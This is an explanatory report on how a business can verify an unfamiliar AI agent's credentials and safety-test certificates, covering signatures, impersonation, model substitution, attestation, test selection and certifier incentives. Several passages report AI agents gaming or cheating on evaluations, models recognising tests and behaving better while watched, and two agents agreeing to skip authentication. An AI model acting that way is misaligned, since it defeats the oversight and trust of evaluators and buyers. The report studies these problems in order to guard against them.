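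The tests covered several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Each model ran the exchange 100 times inside each domain and 10 times between domains. Agents using GPT-4.1 almost always completed the exchange between domains and inside the second domain, but they had a low completion rate inside the first, although the instructions were largely the same. Some agents requested data they had already received. Others waited indefinitely for a message or disagreed about which step they had reached. In several cases a model misspelt or dropped part of a credential while passing it on, so the signature no longer matched.

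These failures are inconvenient but safe, because they turn away honest agents without letting dishonest ones in. In one of at least 840 runs, however, an agent failed to authenticate itself while requesting or issuing a credential, and the two agents agreed that authentication in one direction was enough to go ahead, contrary to their instructions. The experiment measured reliability, and nobody was trying to talk the agents into skipping a step, whereas a fraudster would try many times and choose its words carefully.

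Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that their results depend heavily on their implementation and do not show that handing such procedures to a language model is fundamentally impractical. They still plan to move credential handling into fixed code and let the model decide when to start a dialogue, what to disclose and how to read free-text claims. The buyer should divide the work in the same way. Fixed code should run the first four checks and block the deposit if any of them fails, and the language model should not be able to override it. Newer models probably copy text more accurately than the ones in the experiment, but an agent that is able to skip a check could still be persuaded to do so. Fixed code is also much quicker. Key lookups and program execution took less than 1 per cent of the total time. The team attributes the long completion times to the many calls to the language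 models and, in the exchange between domains, to unexplained delays in closing the A2A dialogue as well.

### Impersonation on the open web

Many agents don't present any credential and just state a name. Visitors to a website send a user-agent string, a line of text in which their software identifies itself, and anyone can copy another agent's string. In a test reported in *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, DataDome sent requests to 698,214 reachable sites under the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software uses when it visits a page for a user. Of these sites, 79.7 per cent let the request through and 17.8 per cent blocked or challenged it. Any of them could have spotted the fake, because OpenAI publishes the network addresses from which the real agent connects.

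DataDome's test doesn't quite support its conclusion that nearly 80 per cent of websites can't tell a real agent from an impostor. Most public web pages are open to everyone, and a site that would admit a visitor under any name has little reason to check the name. DataDome doesn't report how many of the sites let in a bot with no name or an ordinary browser, so it is unclear how often the false name made a difference. The company also sells protection against bots. The result matters most for sites that give recognised agents privileges such as higher request limits. The manufacturer would be doing something similar if it sent a deposit because it recognised a name.

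Impersonation makes up a small part of the traffic that DataDome sees. DataDome recorded 7.9 billion requests from AI agents in January and February 2026. The two most impersonated names were Meta's meta-externalagent, with 16.4 million spoofed requests, and ChatGPT-User, with 7.9 million. Together, these spoofed requests equal about 0.3 per cent of the total. Perplexity's crawler had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4 per cent of the requests made in its name. These counts leave out impostors that DataDome didn't detect. They also cover visits to websites, where a false name gains the visitor little, so they are a poor guide to the share of impostors among strangers who ask for a deposit.

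### Stolen and lent keys

The fourth check shows that the agent can use the right key, but not that it obtained the key legitimately. The risk is greatest with API keys, which are secret strings that a program sends with its requests. Whoever obtains the string can pose as the agent. Biometric Update reports that in a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders by the software company Gravitee, 46 per cent still authenticated agents with API keys shared between agents. If five agents share a key, the recipient can't tell which of them is calling, and the operator can't cut off one without cutting off the rest.

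A private key is safer because the agent sends only signatures made with it, and nobody can work out the key from them. But if the operator keeps the key in an ordinary file, as the TU Berlin team did for simplicity, a thief who breaks into the supplier's server can copy it. Some operators prevent copying by keeping the key in a chip that signs without releasing it, although an intruder who controls the agent can still use the chip to sign.

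Lending is harder to prevent because the holder cooperates. An honest supplier could let another firm's agent use its key for a fee, and the first four checks would still pass. The buyer can limit the damage by accepting only short-lived credentials. It can also ask for something a borrower would find awkward to supply, such as a bank account in the supplier's registered name.

### A different model behind the same name

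The model's name in a credential is only text, and other formats have the same limitation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes adding details about agents to the tokens that websites already use for logins. Each token would have to name the agent's provider, model and instance, while the model's version would be only recommended. These fields record what somebody declared, so an operator could declare Company X's best model and then switch to a cheaper one, or to one more likely to mislead customers.

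Outsiders can check whether a provider has swapped the model by comparing outputs. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin repeatedly sent the same prompts to a commercial service and to a trusted copy of the model it claimed to run, then tested statistically whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across a range of alterations. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Such differences can also come from compressing a model to save memory or from a software bug, so they don't prove that a provider was cheating.

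A pass on such a test is moderate evidence. If the test passes 95 per cent of services that run the right model and 22.6 per cent of those that don't, a pass multiplies the odds that a service runs the right model by 4.2. A provider that is trying to hide the switch will pass more often. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text are weak at detecting subtle changes, such as a lightly compressed model or a service that sends only some of its requests to the substitute. The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word are stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

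The manufacturer has a harder task than these researchers. The supplier's agent has its own instructions and tools, so its answers would differ from those of Company X's bare model even if it ran on that model unaltered. The supplier could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to Company X's model.

If Company X hosts the model on its own servers, it could sign a receipt for each answer, stating which version of the model produced it. The supplier could still edit the answer before sending it on, but the buyer could detect the edit if the receipt included a hash of the original answer.

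### What the verified claim supports

If the supplier's agent passes all five checks, the buyer knows who made the model and can look up Company X's published evaluations and any known incidents involving that version. If the buyer has records of how agents with this origin behaved in earlier deals, it can start from their base rate instead of the rate for all unfamiliar agents.

The claim may also help the buyer find someone to hold liable, depending on whether Company X builds and operates the whole agent or only rents a model to the supplier and never sees the deal. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction yet has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. Unless Company X has promised otherwise in writing, the buyer should assume that it is not liable for this use of its model and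 that any lost deposit would have to be recovered from the supplier.

None of the five checks shows that the supplier is honest, and they usually don't show that the agent still has the instructions and tools it had when Company X signed.

How much the claim should raise the buyer's confidence therefore depends on which customers Company X gives the credential to. The credential may be worth almost nothing if every customer that rents a model gets one. Suppose instead that Company X checks each customer's business registration and cuts off those that commit fraud, so that 60 per cent of sound agents hold the credential and only 20 per cent of unsound ones do. Sound agents are then three times as likely as unsound ones to hold it, so seeing the credential would raise a 50 per cent chance that the agent is sound to 75 per cent. That gain comes entirely from Company X's checks on its customers,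 not from the quality of its model.

### Proof in place of trusted issuers

Some researchers hope to do without trusted issuers. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a new research centre, announced itself on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The grant is part of *Scaling Trust*, ARIA's programme of nearly £50 million for research and tools that let AI agents coordinate securely.

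CCTI uses the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a new supplier. The supplier's agent claims that it meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable. The records needed to check these claims are confidential, and human auditors are too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale. CCTI aims to tie data cryptographically to its source, then let the supplier prove facts about the data without disclosing it or relying on a trusted intermediary. Its hypothesis is that agents could then reach agreements that would otherwise fail. It has not yet published results, but ARIA argues that the techniques behind the idea, advanced cryptography and secure hardware, are becoming practical.

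If the supplier could prove directly which model is running, the buyer would not need to trust anyone's account of it.

Hardware attestation is the closest thing to such a proof for a running model. A secure chip computes a hash of the software loaded into a protected area, which can include the model's weights and the agent's instructions. The chip signs the hash with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. According to Nagabhushanaradhya, the recipient must then verify the signature, compare the hash with a known-good value, and use a nonce and a timestamp to check that the evidence is fresh. This is a much better version of the fifth check because it measures the software instead of relying on a declared name.

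The buyer still depends on Company X, which alone can say with authority which hash belongs to its model. The buyer also has to trust that the chip maker designed the chip well and guarded its keys. The evidence covers only what was in the protected area when the chip measured it. It doesn't cover tools that run on other machines, and an attacker can still mislead the agent later with a prompt injection.

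Recent attacks have shown that it also matters who has physical access to the machine. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack on secure hardware from Intel and AMD. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted the keys that sign attestations and could then forge evidence that an unprotected machine was protected. They could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. The chip makers do not consider physical attacks of this kind something their products should defend against. This is a problem for the buyer, because the supplier it distrusts may have the server in its own building. Evidence from a machine at a large cloud provider would be more convincing, but the buyer would then be trusting the provider to keep the supplier away from the hardware.

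A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, and it doesn't depend on secure chips. Company X could publish a commitment to its model, a short string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. Whoever runs the model could then prove that a particular answer came from those weights. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving a complete run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That might be fast enough for one important answer, but not for every message in a negotiation.

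The proof also doesn't show that the data behind it is true. The supplier can prove that its accounts show a healthy profit without revealing them, even if the accounts are false. CCTI's plan to tie data to its source reduces this problem, but the source can also be wrong or dishonest. If the supplier's own sensor measures its emissions, somebody has to vouch that the sensor is accurate and that the supplier hasn't moved it.

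Finally, "financially stable" can't be proved mathematically, so someone has to choose a statement that can be, such as "our account held more than €100,000 on 30 June". A failing company could make that true for a day with borrowed money, so the buyer, rather than the supplier, should choose the statement, the period and the source. For a bank balance, the natural source is a signed statement from the bank, which is a third-party credential.

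## Checking a claim that an agent passed a safety test

The checks on signatures, dates and keys also work on the buyer's second credential. If they succeed, the laboratory signed the claim "passed a safety test" for the agent presenting the credential. The earlier calculations assumed a test that passes 95 per cent of sound agents and 2 per cent of unsound ones. The claim doesn't show whether the laboratory's test is nearly that accurate, so the buyer has to find out what the test was.

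### Five things to find out

1. Which test the laboratory used, and which version. "Safety" can mean that an agent refuses to help build weapons, resists prompt injection or keeps customers' data private. None of these tells the manufacturer much about whether its parts will arrive. Test authors also revise their tests, so one name can refer to an easier or a harder set of tasks a year later.
2. What counted as passing. Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. If an agent resisted all 200 simulated attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent, and an attacker with 100 independent tries would then have a 78 per cent chance of getting through.
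3. How many attempts the operator had, and whether it could change the agent between them.
4. Who ran the test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, separates confirmatory assessments, in which an outsider examines how a developer did its own tests, from robustness assessments, in which the outsider applies independent methods. Both can lead to a signed statement from a third party, but in a confirmatory assessment the developer may have designed and run every test.
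5. Whether the laboratory tested the model alone or the whole agent. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and a scaffold, which adds tools and memory. A laboratory that only chats with the model never sees what the agent does with a payment tool.

Reid and colleagues also distinguish between succeeding under given conditions and succeeding consistently over repeated trials, which matters more in many settings. A buyer that relies on an agent for every order should therefore ask how many times the laboratory ran each task.

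### A credential with a score of 0.785

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, describe a system in which an issuer examines an agent before it signs anything. The issuer obtains a signed statement from whoever set up the agent. It identifies the model by looking for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in text that the agent writes on request. It then sends test queries to each tool the agent claims to have and runs standard benchmarks. The paper prints an example of the resulting credential, and these are its main lines:

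| Line | What the buyer learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Type and description: a capability credential for "planning and tool usage" | The test measured ability | Anything about safety |
| Rating system: AgentBench v0.2 (Comprehensive), version v0.2.1 | The benchmark and its exact version | Which parts of it the issuer ran |
| Rating value: 0.785 out of 1.000 | The overall score | A pass mark, and the number of tasks and runs |
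| Four sub-scores: 0.82, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.89 | Results for household planning, web shopping, operating a computer and lateral-thinking puzzles | How much the results vary from run to run |
| Report address | Where to find the full test report | A fingerprint of the report, to show whether anyone has changed it since |
| Dataset hash | A fingerprint of the test data | The data |

The overall score is the plain average of the four sub-scores, so a good result on puzzles makes up for a weaker one on operating a computer. The original AgentBench, from 2023, had eight environments, and the example gives scores for four. None measures honesty, so a competent fraudster's agent could do well on all of them.

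The characters printed in the paper for the dataset hash match the start of the hash of an empty file. They are almost certainly a placeholder, which is harmless in an illustration. In a real credential, the same string would mean that the issuer had hashed an empty file, and a buyer who only checked that the field was filled in would accept it.

The printed example has no issuer, date or signature, though a real credential would, since the issuer signs each one in this design. More seriously, the example omits the number of attempts and the agent's instructions and tools on the day of the test. The operator also has some influence over which test its agent takes, because the issuer chooses benchmarks to suit the agent's declared field of work.

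Xu and colleagues offer a proof that an attacker has almost no chance of passing off a forged identity or a false current state. The proof assumes that issuers do their work correctly, so it does not show whether the agent fairly earned its score of 0.785.

The system also lets a buyer run a small test of its own just before a deal. In one example, the agent must summarise a text, look up the date with one named tool and compute a hash with another, all within a time limit. The test can show whether an agent is online and its tools work, but a dishonest supplier's agent would pass it easily.

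### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

Companies have begun to advertise certificates for agents. In August 2026, the maker of the coding tool Cursor added one called AIUC-1 to its security page, with certificates and reports available on request, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026). AIUC-1 is named after a standard from the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC set out the standard's requirements in a July 2026 filing to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

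The certificate covers a particular agentic system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* states that a test of the underlying model alone cannot establish whether the configured system is properly controlled. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written from the viewpoint of Schellman, an accredited auditor, explains that AIUC runs its tests on the system in production. This is an advantage over a benchmark score for a model. However, Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data flows. A vendor could certify its customer-service agent and use a different agent to collect deposits.

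Two certified agents may also have met different requirements. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate and contributes to the standard, says the standard has 51 requirements and that the controls under them depend on what the agent can do. Some requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users intervene while the agent runs. Others can be met largely through documentation. The two on misuse for cyberattacks and for weapons of mass destruction require the operator to "implement or document" guardrails.

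Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. They cover adversarial attacks such as prompt injection, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, other risks the customer defines, made-up answers and unauthorised use of tools. ElevenLabs reports thousands of simulated attacks. The standard calls for a record of what the testers did, what they found and what the operator fixed, but its text on these six requirements sets no numerical pass mark or limit on attempts.

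The number of attempts matters because operators can repair an agent before it is certified. According to Sigman, AIUC looks for gaps, helps the operator close them, and runs the technical tests, and then the auditor reviews the evidence. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. Repairing an agent before testing it makes it safer, and other certifiers also let companies fix problems. A company whose system fails one of UL's product tests may propose a fix and have it tested again, according to UL's *What happens if a laboratory test of a selected evaluation determines that...*. The certificate then describes the repaired system, and the buyer can't tell from it how many rounds of repair were needed.

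AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates. According to Zeltser, it also sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He compares AIUC to the rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear losses on certified agents. That gives AIUC a good reason to be careful if the insurance covers the kind of loss the buyer fears, so the buyer would need to know whose losses the policy covers. In the filing, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence".

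For the manufacturer, the main gap is that AIUC-1 mostly covers agents that malfunction or are hijacked, rather than agents working for a dishonest supplier. The filing gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. But a supplier that intends to keep the deposit and send nothing has authorised its agent to ask for the money, and an agent that does only what its operator allows can pass the tests on tool use. The tests for harmful outputs do include deception, which is closer to the manufacturer's concern. However, if the operator has told the agent that the parts are in stock, the agent may not be knowingly deceiving anyone.

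A buyer shown an AIUC-1 certificate should ask for the report behind it and the latest quarterly results because, as Zeltser notes, the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The buyer should then check whether the agent, model version and tools in the report match those the supplier is offering.

### Faulty tests

A test can also give wrong results. SWE-bench Verified, long the leading benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 real software problems and uses automated tests to check each attempted fix. OpenAI published this version in 2024 after human developers had screened the problems for quality. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the problems. At least 59.4 per cent of those 138 had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

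The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models often failed and so the most likely to have faults. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16 per cent of the 500 in the whole benchmark. That is still a lot for a benchmark that people had already checked by hand. Safety tests may be harder to get right, because someone has to judge whether a reply to a customer was deceptive, whereas a program can run a piece of code to see whether it works.

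The two faults that OpenAI found have very different effects on a credential. If the laboratory's test wrongly rejected a fifth of the sound agents that would otherwise pass, the likelihood ratio would only fall from 47.5 to 38 (0.76 / 0.02). This would be hard on honest suppliers, but the buyer would lose little. If instead some unsound agents had seen the answers, so that 10 per cent of all unsound agents passed, the ratio would fall to 9.5 (0.95 / 0.10). A buyer checking a test for faults should therefore look first for those that let unsound agents pass.

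### Choosing which attempt to show

An unsound agent with a 2 per cent chance of passing will probably fail on any one attempt. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance that it fails every time is 0.98 to the power of 20, or 67 per cent, so it passes at least once with a probability of 33 per cent. A sound agent is almost certain to pass at least once. If the operator shows only the pass, the credential is worth much less:

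| Attempts allowed | Chance that an unsound agent passes at least once | Likelihood ratio | Chance the holder is sound, if half of applicants are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 47.5 | 97.9% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10.4 | 91.2% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 3.0 | 75.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 1.6 | 61.1% |

If the test is public, an operator can build 50 variants of its agent, test them all privately and submit the best one to the laboratory. Application fees don't prevent this, because they only limit how often the operator will try the test at the laboratory.

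Whether this works depends on why the best variant did well. If it was lucky, it will again have a 2 per cent chance of passing when the laboratory runs the test. If it happens to suit those particular tasks, it will pass again whenever the laboratory uses them, so the laboratory would need new tasks to expose it.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Vaughan (2026), in *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, reports that allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised attack success rates in security tests from 57 to 80 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so some targets evidently resist however often the attacker tries. Similarly, an agent with a deep flaw may fail all 20 of its tests, in which case the 33 per cent is too high. It may be too low if the operator studies each failure and adjusts the agent before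 the next attempt. Vaughan's figures also mean that a laboratory that tries each attack only once will overestimate how well an agent resists repeated attacks.

The best-known case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors compared answers from two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers had tested many private variants there and could choose which scores became public. Meta had tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 equally good variants each get a noisy score, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high through luck alone.

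Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed some of the figures. It said that it had described its policy on pre-release testing since March 2024, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. It rejected the proposed limit on private variants but was open to changing how often voters saw each model.

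LMArena had changed its policies earlier that spring, after a related dispute. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, had reached second place, but Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena added the released version, which ranked far lower. New votes on a released model gradually remove the effect of luck from its score, but they don't help a reader who is looking at another version's score.

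### Agents that cheat or recognise the test

Agents can also get good scores by cheating, for example by finding the answers or tampering with the program that scores them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

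The same test runs produced two numbers that differ by a factor of about 24. A credential with either number would be misleading unless it also states how cheating was counted. METR was measuring ability, but a safety test has the same problem if the agent can access the log that the scorer reads. Knowing that the agent cheated may also be more useful to the buyer than the score, because an agent that exploits a loophole to satisfy a scorer might also exploit one in a contract.

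An agent that behaves well because it has recognised the test is harder to detect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests showed signs that the model had privately considered whether it was being tested. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research found so much openly stated suspicion of being tested in an early version of the model that it did not think its preliminary tests could support a conclusion about the model's alignment.

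These rates don't show how many agents pass falsely, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise. But there is some evidence that suspicion affects behavior. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with suspicion in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behaved somewhat worse in some of the tests.

Suppose one unsound agent in ten recognises the laboratory's test and behaves well until it is over. The ratio then falls from 47.5 to 8.1, as it did when a tenth of unsound applicants skipped the test. In this case, though, every test took place, so an inspector checking the laboratory's files would find nothing wrong. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't help, because the agent recognises those too.

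An operator can also deliberately make an agent behave better when it is being tested. For example, the operator can tell the agent to be scrupulous with any customer whose network address belongs to a testing laboratory, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected a test.

### Remedies and their costs

A laboratory can keep its test items secret, so that operators can't rehearse them and models are less likely to have seen them in training. Secret items also help when an operator makes many attempts and reports only a pass. An unsound agent with a 2 per cent chance of passing each test has a 33.2 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. If the laboratory then gives it a single further test with new items, its chance of passing both stages falls to 0.7 per cent. The ratio of a sound agent's chance of passing to an unsound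 agent's rises from 3.0 to about 143. The gain will be smaller if the unsound agent first passed because of something that also helps it on the new test, rather than by luck.

The laboratory has to keep writing new test items, because an operator that hosts its own agent sees everything the laboratory sends to it. Keeping the items secret also prevents outsiders from finding flawed ones, as they can with a public benchmark. One compromise is to publish a hash of the items before the test, show the items to an independent reviewer and release them once they are no longer in use. The hash lets a reviewer confirm that the laboratory used the items it had committed to.

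Registering attempts means the laboratory records each one before it begins, under the operator's name, and puts the count in the credential. The count can completely change what a pass means. With the same test and an unchanged agent, a pass on the first attempt gives a ratio of 47.5. If the agent fails once and then passes, the ratio is 2.4, because sound agents rarely fail. If it fails twice and then passes, the ratio is 0.12, so the buyer should be less confident in that agent than in one the buyer knows nothing about.

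This is harsh on honest operators who fail, repair the real fault and then pass, because their earlier failures were by a version of the agent that no longer exists. The register should therefore include what changed between attempts. Every laboratory that offers the test also needs to take part, or operators will make their failed attempts at one that doesn't report to the register and then pass at one that does. Even with full participation, the register won't show practice runs that operators carry out themselves.

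Testing the deployed agent with its actual instructions and tools can reveal behaviour that a test of the underlying model alone could miss. But if the test runs on a live system, the agent can place real orders or send real money. A laboratory can avoid this by giving the agent a sealed-off copy of its surroundings, though the agent may then recognise the test more easily.

The laboratory could avoid both problems by ordering parts anonymously, as an ordinary customer. This would be the most useful test for the manufacturer. If the laboratory placed 40 orders and all of them arrived, the true rate of non-delivery for similar orders would probably be below about 7 per cent. The test takes weeks, someone has to pay for the parts, and the laboratory has to repeat it when the supplier changes its agent. It also shows little about how the supplier would handle a deposit much larger than the laboratory's.

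Publishing failures would let buyers see which attacks worked and which laboratories ever fail anyone. But it would also help attackers, and operators would prefer laboratories that don't publish failures, unless every laboratory had to. One AIUC-1 requirement has operators limit what they disclose about system configurations and performance metrics, to avoid helping attackers. A laboratory could publish the number and type of failures immediately and the details after the operator has fixed them, or show the full report only to buyers who agree to keep it confidential.

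Longer reports are already normal elsewhere. UMass Chan Medical School's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* lists the contents of its own assessment reports, including the system's version and configuration, the dates, the scenarios, the patterns of failure and the limits of the findings. A credential could give the same information in a few lines: "Sales agent 3.1, running X-Large 4.2 with payment and stock tools, resisted 198 of 200 injection attempts in version 2 of the test (pass mark 195), first registered attempt, 12 September 2026." A supplier with such a result loses little by showing it. If neither the supplier nor the laboratory will tell the buyer how many times the agent attempted the test, the buyer would do better to assume 20 attempts than one, and so to treat the pass as worth about 3 instead of 47.5.

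## Judging whether the issuer is honest and competent

The buyer relies on the laboratory to report the pass mark, the version of the test and the number of attempts, and the laboratory could misreport any of them. It has a motive to do so because the supplier pays its fee, and a laboratory that fails many agents will lose suppliers to more lenient rivals. The buyer loses money if the pass is false, but the buyer isn't the laboratory's customer.

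### Who pays, and who can shop around

Economists have studied this conflict mainly in credit ratings, where a firm that sells bonds pays an agency to rate them. In "issuer shopping", the firm approaches several agencies and publishes only the ratings it likes. "Issuer" in that phrase means the firm selling the bonds, which corresponds here to the supplier rather than the laboratory.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) describes how sellers shopped for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency showed the seller a proposed rating and typically collected its fee only if the seller published it. A seller who disliked the rating could try another agency, and investors didn't see the ratings the seller had turned down.

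Ratings shopping can mislead buyers even if every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that each agency's ratings are right on average. The highest of several ratings will still tend to be too high, for the same reason as with private variants on Chatbot Arena. If honest laboratories' scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the better of two scores will be about 2.8 points too high on average, and the best of five about 5.8.

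In their model, sellers shop for ratings only when the product is hard to rate. Agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so the seller gains little by hiding a rating and does better to publish them all, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Ratings of complex products differ enough to make shopping worthwhile. Investors who don't know that products have become more complex will still trust the ratings, because past ratings were unbiased. Laboratories that test AI agents use different attacks, tools and pass marks, so they will probably disagree often, and suppliers will have good reason to shop.

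If buyers paid for ratings, they would have no reason to hide the bad ones. But each buyer would prefer to let somebody else pay, and Skreta and Veldkamp warn that the market for ratings could then collapse. Rating agencies charged investors until the early 1970s. Photocopiers, which made ratings easy to share, are the usual explanation for why they stopped, and test results for agents are even easier to copy.

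### Whether competition between issuers helps

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, finds that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard. It can still keep a large share of the gains from trade, because buyers would assume that a supplier without the certificate had fallen below the standard. Even a good supplier therefore has to pay for a certificate that doesn't distinguish it from a mediocre one. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know. By this reasoning, the buyer should welcome a second laboratory, which might attract the best suppliers by publishing detailed scores.

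Bolton and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, an agency gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, and may lie about it to earn the fee. It loses reputation if an investment it rated highly defaults. Some investors allow for the agency's conflict of interest, while "trusting" investors take ratings at face value. A second agency could give investors more information, but it also gives the seller another chance to get a good rating to show trusting investors. For a broad range of assumptions, the market works less well with two agencies than with one.

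These models disagree because they make different assumptions about what certifiers and sellers can do. Lizzeri's certifier commits to a rule about what it will disclose. Rating agencies make no such commitment, as Bolton and colleagues point out, and the sellers they rate can suppress a bad rating. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, agencies never lie, but sellers can choose which ratings to publish, so having more agencies also makes the published ratings worse. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn that supports the pessimistic view. It found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as Fitch became a stronger competitor to the two largest agencies.

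The pessimistic models fit today's agent credentials better, since a supplier can usually keep quiet about a failed test. Automated buyers may make the problem worse, because a buying agent that accepts any validly signed pass makes inflated ratings profitable, just as trusting investors do.

Bolton and colleagues recommend that sellers pay before they see the rating and that every rating become public. Paying upfront removes the agency's reason to inflate the rating, and publishing every rating stops the seller from shopping for a favorable one. They also want someone to oversee the agencies' methods, because an agency that earns the same fee whatever it finds has less reason to invest in accuracy.

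### How large a payment makes cheating profitable

An issuer's future business gives it a reason to stay honest. Suppose a laboratory that issues certificates earns $100,000 a year in profit and values each year's profit at 0.9 of the previous year's. Its future profits are then worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) × $100,000, or $900,000. Suppose also that signing a false certificate carries a 5 per cent chance of getting caught and losing the whole business. The expected loss is 5 per cent of $900,000, so any payment above $45,000 makes cheating profitable.

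| Situation | Payment above which cheating is profitable |
|---|---|
| As above | $45,000 |
| The chance of getting caught is 20% | $180,000 |
| The chance of getting caught is 1% | $9,000 |
| Getting caught costs only a tenth of future business | $4,500 |
| The laboratory values next year at 0.5 of this one, perhaps because it may close | $5,000 |
| A rival takes half of its business | $22,500 |

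A fraudster won't pay more for a credential than it expects to earn from it. If the credential is worth $20,000 to the fraudster, the laboratory in the first row will refuse any offer, while a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance of getting caught will accept. An issuer that gets caught may also lose far less than its whole business. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle a case over more than 1,000 missed recertifications, which is less than $200 for each.

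A laboratory can also gain without taking a bribe, by skipping tests. If a test costs it $1,500, skipping one is profitable whenever the chance of getting caught is below 1 in 600. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, describes a German laboratory that carried out 40,000 dubious tests for mad cow disease, mainly to cut costs. The government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle in January 2002.

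Strausz works out what a certifier must charge to stay honest. In his model, products are worth between 0 and 1, and buyers discover a product's quality after they buy it. Once a certifier lies, nobody trusts it again. If tests cost nothing and the certifier receives the full value of any bribe, a certifier that charges 0.25 will stay honest as long as it values the next period at least 0.86 times as much as the current one. If price competition pushes its fee down to 0.1, it must value the next period at least 0.92 times as much. The laboratory in the example, which values the next period 0.9 times as much, would therefore stay honest at a fee of 0.25 but take bribes at 0.1.

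Strausz concludes that honest certification favours high prices and a single large certifier, which has the most future business to lose. But Lizzeri's result suggests that such a certifier may tell buyers very little. A buyer therefore can't judge a laboratory by the number of its competitors alone, and should also check whether the laboratory's fee covers a real test.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

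In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether auditors become more honest if they don't depend on the firms they audit. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

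Under this system's rules, the regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could bar those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, and plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480), so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

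The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed their audits in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
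4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the usual system. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured at both groups of plants:

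| Measure | Usual system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
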